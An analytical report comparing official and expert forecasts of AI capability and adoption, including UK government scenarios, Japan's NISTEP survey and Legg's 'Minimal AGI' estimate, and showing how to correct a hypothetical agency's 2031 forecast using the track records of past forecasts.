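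The safety report is therefore not independent of the OECD's scenarios. The OECD interviewed nine people for them, including the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and Clare and Prunkl commented on the OECD's paper. The British scenarios involved some of the same people. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, were among the outside experts who advised on them. The UK's AI Security Institute helped to write them, and the OECD had interviewed one of its staff.

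Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and consulting the same people helps governments plan on common assumptions. But if those people share a blind spot, all three documents probably have it. Some of those consulted also have little reason to play down fast progress. Bengio has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years, and the AI Security Institute exists to study them.

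### Britain's five scenarios

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published an update to its 2023 AI scenarios. It had built the originals with more than 70 experts, who began with five uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 team kept the method, added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the scenarios with help from 13 government bodies and 16 outside experts.

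The five scenarios describe three possible levels of AI ability in 2030. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

None of the five scenarios resembles the OECD's scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and finishes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The equivalent scenario in the 2023 set was "AI Disappoints", and the team changed it because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively. The slowest AI progress that British officials plan for is therefore faster than it was three years ago. The change was a reasonable response to the evidence,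 but the new set is of little use for testing a policy against an abrupt halt.

Events since June fit more than one path. AI's mathematical results in the second half of 2026 are closer to the middle path, where AI far outperforms experts in mathematics, than to the slow path, where it is still poor at producing new insights. But none of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for staff on its own research tasks, which fits the slow path, where AI is weak at open-ended work.

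The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of the project, so users of the scenarios have to make their own estimates. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and used only the three faster ones, giving the two slow ones no weight in that exercise. The department may be right, but it reached this judgement without anyone having to state or defend a probability.

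### One topic among 836

Of these official exercises, only Japan's twelfth survey asks a large number of experts for dates. Between June and September 2024, NISTEP surveyed researchers in two rounds on topics in eight fields. It asked how important each development was, when they expected it, how Japan compared with other countries and what Japan should do first. More than 4,700 experts took part, according to Kyakkan Nippon's *Coexistence by Blending and Crossing Boundaries* (2026), an article on the final report published that March.

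Human-level AI is one of the survey's 44 AI topics, described as a general-purpose AI that performs at least as well as experts. Respondents gave it an importance score of 79, compared with 86 for using AI to create jobs and halve working hours, and 78 for how to respond if AI surpasses people. Kishimoto and Tomizawa list these scores but not the forecast dates. The five topics rated most important in the whole survey were recycling battery materials, managing urban floods, warning of failing river banks, keeping intruders out of control systems and forecasting severe weather.

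The respondents answered about a year before AI systems first reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so their answers on AI may already be out of date. General-purpose models can now do at least one of the things the respondents were asked about, which is proposing procedures for scientific experiments.

NISTEP (2024) links the survey to the government's science and innovation plan for 2026–30, so researchers again had a reason to make their own fields look important. The final report also includes a vision of 2050 in which people live alongside AI and robots as partners. It recommends stopping short of full automation in some areas to leave room for human creativity, which is a policy goal rather than a prediction.

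### Forecasts with probabilities

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month the institute puts new questions to superforecasters, members of the public and a group of experts that began with 339 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. The institute has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on the risks of AI, but frequent questions with checkable answers limit how much anyone's preferences can affect the record.

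One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose this scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. That figure is a predicted share of the panel, not the probability of rapid progress, since an expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23 percent of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

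Respondents to the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and their median date for this was 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, their median date was 2116. Researchers know the technology well, but their careers and grants depend on it. They also answered before AI companies released models that work through a problem step by step before replying, and these models account for much of the progress since.

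The nearest dates come from Google DeepMind. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50 percent and provisionally estimated it at 65 percent (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. In October, the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029 (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *"It's Soon"*).

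Both work for a company that sells AI and competes for money, computing power and staff, and forecasting an early date helps with all of these. But an early date can also invite regulation, and people inside a laboratory see models before the public does. Legg has also been unusually consistent. In a 2011 blog post, the mean of his forecast for human-level AI was already 2028. He has kept to that date for 15 years, whereas the Japanese forecasts for controlling cancer moved later with every survey. The date could still be wrong, and it is easier to be consistent when an early guess has been lucky so far.

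### What counts as AGI

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI does the kinds of mental work people typically can | before 2028 | 65% |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 | none given |
| Government Office for Science, middle path | AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | by 2030 | none given |
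| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | from 2029 | none given |
| Hobbs and colleagues, AGI variant | AI reaches human level on all nine indicators, including physical ones | by 2030 | none given |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 50% |

Legg and the researchers give dates about 20 years apart, for very different events. A system could meet Legg's standard even if it cost more than the person it replaced or couldn't fix a pipe. Either shortcoming would disqualify it under the researchers' question. Hassabis's date is a year or two later than Legg's, but they don't necessarily disagree either. Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Very few people could do that, and Legg's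 standard only requires what people can typically do.

The Government Office for Science uses more than one definition of AGI in the same document. The glossary defines it as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks, a standard met in three of the document's five scenarios. The evidence chapter cites a definition that requires AI to do any cognitive task a person can, which only the Take-Off scenario comes close to meeting. None of the five scenarios meets the OECD's definition, because even in Take-Off robots are capable in many industries and roles but not at human level in general. Partly because definitions differ, the office advises officials not to fixate on AGI and points out that AI could transform society before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

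Some disagreement remains even when forecasts use similar definitions. Legg's Minimal AGI is close to the AI in the middle British path, which can do most of what a remote worker does. In Transformation Economy, AI reaches that level from 2029, but Legg thinks it will more likely than not do so before 2028. The OECD's interviewees disagreed with Legg even more, and some doubted that AI would match people in the coming decades.

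The researchers' median date for machines that could do every occupation was 69 years later than their median for machines that could do every task. Definitions can't explain this gap, since machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 2016 answers were inconsistent in the same way.

### From ability to jobs

The dates in the table are for AI's capabilities, and forecasting its effect on work also requires forecasting how businesses will adopt it. In two of the British scenarios, AI has the same abilities but adoption differs. In Augmented Growth, about half of businesses adopt AI at the pace of smartphones in the 2010s, people stay involved in most tasks, and real wages rise for the majority. In Transformation Economy, most businesses adopt it at unprecedented speed, and it displaces a large share of the people who do cognitive work.

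The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines advances in AI with trends in workers' skills to describe four possible futures for jobs in 2030. It draws on the views of corporate strategy chiefs and other experts. Strategy chiefs know how their own companies are likely to use AI, but they see the job market from the employer's side.

In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2023 and 2033 the number of software developers would grow by 17.9 percent and the number of insurance claims adjusters would fall by 4.4 percent. Its staff look for occupations whose tasks current AI could speed up and adjust the projections, assuming that technology usually changes employment gradually. They gave no probabilities and didn't say how capable they expected AI to be in 2033.

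The BLS projections and Legg's forecast could both come true if organisations change slowly enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that such slow change is normal. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan also have a stake in the argument, since they made their names as critics of AI hype and argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology".

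British figures give some support to forecasts of slow adoption. The Government Office for Science reports that, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, only about one in four firms uses AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. The counterargument is that earlier technologies needed people to reorganise work around them, whereas an AI that can do a whole remote job might replace the person doing it. The British team reasons that if such an AI becomes much cheaper than an employee, firms that adopt it early will outcompete the rest, and some will accept legal risks to get ahead.

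The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a job AI can do without a person to supervise it, answer for mistakes and deal with the unexpected. The British team concedes that laws, habits or costs could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable, but none of its five scenarios describes that future.

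## Adjusting an AI timeline for the historical record

A planner can adjust an AI timeline using the record of earlier forecasts. If those forecasts typically took twice as long to come true as expected, the planner would double the predicted wait. The result depends on which earlier forecasts the planner chooses.

### One forecast, two events

Suppose that in December 2026 an agency publishes a forecast with a median date of 2031. The event must be exact enough for a stranger to grade, and the agency could define it in two ways:

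- **Capability:** at least one AI system completes 95 percent of a random sample of tasks from jobs people do entirely on a computer. It works without help, costs no more than a person and does each task at least as well as the typical person employed to do it.
- **Widespread adoption:** American employers use such systems for at least half the working hours that these jobs took in 2026, without a person checking each result.

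The agency's 2031 date is for the capability. Adoption needs a separate date because employers have to buy the system, trust it and reorganise around it. The 1966 automation commission used a study by Edwin Mansfield in which innovations took one to 15 years to spread to half the firms in an industry. A similar lag would put adoption between 2032 and 2046. Suppose the agency chooses 2036.

### A factor of 2.1 from 1964

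An unsigned chart gives arrival years for 11 of the automation forecasts that Gordon and Helmer collected for RAND in 1964. Each one yields a correction factor:

factor = (actual year − 1964) / (forecast year − 1964)

The panel expected grammatical machine translation in 1978, and the chart dates it to 2015, so the wait was 51 years instead of 14, a factor of 3.6. The one item that arrived on time has a factor of 1. The median factor for the 11 items is about 2.1. Multiplying the agency's five-year wait by 2.1 gives 10.5 years, which moves the capability from 2031 to 2036 or 2037.

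Adding the panel's median delay of 17 years, instead of multiplying, would give 2048. Multiplying is more sensible because a forecast for five years ahead has less room for error than the panel's typical forecast of 20 years ahead. But most of the panel's dates were at least ten years away, so nobody knows whether its factor holds for shorter forecasts.

The chart's arrival years are debatable, but the nine RAND items with independent grades provide a check. Six of them have arrived, judged by first use, and their median factor is 1.4 to 1.7, a range that reflects uncertainty about some of the panel's dates. Counting the three that have not arrived as slower than the other six raises the median to between 1.9 and 2.1. The chart's figure is therefore reasonable for a capability once these failures are included.

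Adoption has taken longer. Only three of the nine items are in widespread use, and even if the other six became widespread tomorrow, the median factor would be at least 2.3. Multiplying the agency's ten-year wait for adoption by that factor gives 2049 or later.

### A factor of 0.5 from recent AI

Recent AI milestones point the other way. The table uses median dates from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, plus one question from the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, about long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude in November 2026.

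| Milestone | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous unsolved mathematics problem (2023 survey) | 27 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 9 | 0.26 |
| Simple algorithms in Python | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Questions with no single right answer | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| High-school history essay | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |
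| World Series of Poker | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The median factor is 0.5, which shortens the agency's wait to 2.5 years and moves the capability to 2028 or 2029. A strict grader might leave out the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, but the median of the other six is 0.55, so the date barely changes.

The two factors measure slightly different things. The researchers estimated when a milestone would be feasible, which the 2023 survey defined as the point when a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. Some milestones may therefore have been feasible a little before anyone demonstrated them, which would make the true factors slightly smaller. For gradual developments, RAND's panel had to estimate the date of a point later than the first demonstration.

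### Widening the range

Multiplying by a median factor shifts the whole forecast but doesn't show how wide its range should be. Suppose the agency gives an 80 percent chance that the wait will be between 2.5 and ten years, or half to twice its median. Multiplying everything by 2.1 produces a range from 2031 to 2047, which still runs from half to twice the new median wait.

Past errors varied more than that. The first automated rapid transit arrived in just over a quarter of the time RAND's panel expected, while the forecast displacement of office workers still hasn't happened after more than five times the expected wait. A range from one third to three times the median wait is closer to this record. If the logarithm of the wait follows a normal curve, that range implies that 19 percent of RAND's forecasts should have come true by their dates. Two of the nine independently graded items, or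 22 percent, did.

The new range should replace the agency's own instead of being added to it, because past errors already include whatever uncertainty the forecasters had.

Some forecasters already use ranges about this wide. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 2060 for advanced AI, with a 90 percent range from 2035 to 2120. A planner who saw only the median would miss both the chance that advanced AI arrives in the 2030s and the chance that it doesn't arrive until the next century.

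### How much weight for each record?

To combine the two records, the planner decides how likely each is to be the right guide and averages their probabilities. If *w* is the weight on RAND's record, then:

P(arrival by a given year) = *w* × P(RAND) + (1 − *w*) × P(recent AI)

The table applies this to the agency's capability forecast, with the wider range for both records.

| Weight on RAND's record | Median wait | Median date | 80 percent range | Chance by 2031 |
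|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 years | 2029 | 2027–2034 | 79% |
| 25% | 3.4 years | 2029 | 2027–2041 | 64% |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 2031 | 2027–2048 | 49% |
| 75% | 7.8 years | 2034 | 2028–2053 | 34% |
| 100% | 10.5 years | 2037 | 2030–2058 | 19% |

With equal weights, the two corrections cancel out and the median returns to 2031. But the range now extends to 2048, while the agency's ended in 2036. A planner can therefore accept the agency's median date and still think the agency was far too confident.

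### Missing items and shared errors

Both factors are too small because they include only forecasts that have come true. The factor of 2.1 leaves out the 13 dated RAND items that have no arrival year in the chart.

The AI record has the same flaw. Three milestones from the 2016 survey, on StarCraft, Angry Birds and folding laundry, had median forecast dates between 2020 and 2022 but had not been reached by 2023. Adding them raises the median factor from 0.5 to 0.8, regardless of when they are reached, and moves the agency's date to 2030. Scott Alexander found that about as many of the survey's 32 milestones were early as late, which suggests a factor near 1. The 0.5 is therefore close to the most favourable reading of the AI record.

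Forecasts from one panel also share their errors. Machine translation and the IQ test both depended on computers learning to handle language, so when that proved hard, both forecasts failed together. If *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, then for estimating an average they are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between forecasts is 0.3, which is only a guess, 11 forecasts provide as much evidence as 2.75 independent ones. The AI milestones may provide even less independent evidence, since better language models helped with most of them.

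Collecting more forecasts doesn't necessarily help, because forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

### Why should these forecasts be compared at all?

Forecasters call this kind of reasoning the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases instead of from its own details. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, note that it has improved accuracy in at least some fields. But they complain that people who use it rarely justify grouping their cases together, beyond saying that the cases look similar.

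They propose testing patterns of this kind by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. RAND's factor does badly on this test. If researchers had discovered how to train large neural networks in the 1990s, translation and several other items would have arrived much earlier, and the factor would have been smaller even though the panel had forecast no better. The AI factor has the same weakness, because it depends on when one family of methods began to work.

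In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that today's AI forecasts need less correction for earlier hype than the popular history suggests. The boom of the early 1980s, for example, seems to have been about commercially useful programs for narrow tasks, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. That weakens the case for a standard discount based on repeated failures, but it doesn't affect RAND's dates, which were for specific machines.

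### The case for discounting the old record

RAND's panel had no measured trend for most of what it forecast, while today's forecasters have several. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that performance has improved in a regular way with computing power and data. Forecasters can now check each year whether progress is on schedule. But no trend shows what level of computing power or test performance is enough for 95 percent of computer-based tasks, so the agency still has to judge that itself.

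AI may also speed up its own development, which no machine on RAND's list could do. Suppose the RAND-adjusted wait of 10.5 years is how long the work would take at today's pace, and AI doubles that pace after three years. The remaining 7.5 years of work would then take 3.75 years, and the capability would arrive around 2033 instead of 2036 or 2037.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the work AI can accelerate. If AI makes half of the research ten times faster but can't speed up the rest, such as slow experiments or building data centres, research overall goes only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers' impressions of the speedup are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial is a good reason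 to measure the acceleration instead of asking people about it.

### The case for keeping it

The old record is most relevant to adoption. According to Sarma and colleagues, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. They add that AI could spread faster because it is software, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But the agency's adoption forecast requires companies to hand over half of their work to AI, which is much harder than opening an account.

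Vague targets are another reason to keep a large correction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, some researchers estimated the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated the chance for particular years. The median was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, so changing the form of the question doubled the predicted wait. That effect is nearly as large as RAND's whole correction. The agency's wording is more precise than most, but people could still disagree about what counts as "without help" or how to sample the tasks.

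Some of today's forecasters also have a financial interest in predicting early dates. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often publish the boldest forecasts, which justify the spending and in turn look more credible because of it. Companies may also invest mainly because they fear that a competitor will develop the technology first. A planner who treats the investment and the forecasts as independent signs that AI will arrive soon is probably counting much of the same evidence twice.

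### Whose forecasts does 2031 resemble?

The factor of 0.5 comes from surveys of researchers, many of whom expected human-level AI to take decades. The agency already expects it within five years. The agency presumably chose 2031 knowing that AI had advanced faster than many earlier forecasts predicted, so shortening the wait again would correct for the same error twice.

A closer match is the group in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The 421 people in this survey were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate:

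| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

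These results suggest a factor near 1 for test scores, which would leave the agency's date at 2031. The factor for revenue is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If it grew steadily from there, it passed the forecast level after about seven months instead of twelve, which gives a factor of about 0.6. But the group expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. A good one-year record is also limited evidence about a five-year forecast.

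Other bold forecasters did worse. *2025 in AI predictions* checked public predictions about 2025 from the previous three years and found that most had overestimated AI's progress. The sample is probably skewed toward overestimates, because people who expect dramatic advances are more likely to publish near-term predictions. Even so, the result is a reason not to apply a factor of 0.5 to every AI forecast.

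The type of task also matters. In the AI table above, the three smallest factors are all for mathematics, where people or computers can check the answers, but the agency's event also includes work that is harder to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions of both kinds for this year. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none had met the target of turning a one-paragraph request into a text adventure game with ten hours of first-rate play.

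For the agency's capability forecast, the record on recent AI deserves more weight than RAND's 1964 list, because the forecast event involves similar systems and happens entirely on computers. But the AI factor should be closer to 1 than to 0.5, given the missing milestones and the agency's already early date. For adoption, RAND's record deserves more weight, because employers still have to reorganise their work, as they did for earlier machines.

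### Starting from how long people have tried

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy is the most detailed published work on reference classes for AI timelines. It estimates how likely AGI would seem to someone who knew how much time, labour and computing power people had put into AI without yet succeeding. It doesn't correct anyone's forecast. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a harder standard than the agency's.

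Davidson treated each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as an attempt that might have succeeded. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N* and the first *n* years have all failed, one version of his model gives the chance of success within the next *k* years as:

*k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

To choose *N*, he considered four reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
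|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Other high-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

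The 11 successful examples in the first class took a median of 75 years. By coincidence, 75 years from 1956 is 2031. But the list leaves out fields that failed, just as the RAND chart leaves out machines that never arrived. Davidson tried to allow for the missing failures in his cautious figure.

His preferred value was about 1/300. With 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the formula gives a 16/379 chance of AGI by 2036, or about 4 percent. With 70 years of failure by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the agency's date of 2031 is 5/374, or 1.3 percent.

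Calendar years may be the wrong unit, because the number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have grown quickly. Versions of the model that count these inputs give higher probabilities. Davidson's weighted average was 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent. He chose the reference classes and the weights by judgement and expected others to reach different answers.

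These low figures don't refute the agency's forecast, because Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems had come to AGI. But we can use them to calculate how strong that evidence must be to justify an even chance of AGI by 2036. Starting from 8 percent, the evidence must be 11.5 times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Starting from 18 percent, 4.6 times as likely is enough. Progress since 2020 could plausibly provide evidence that strong, but a planner who gives AGI an even chance by 2036 should be able to say which results justify that estimate.
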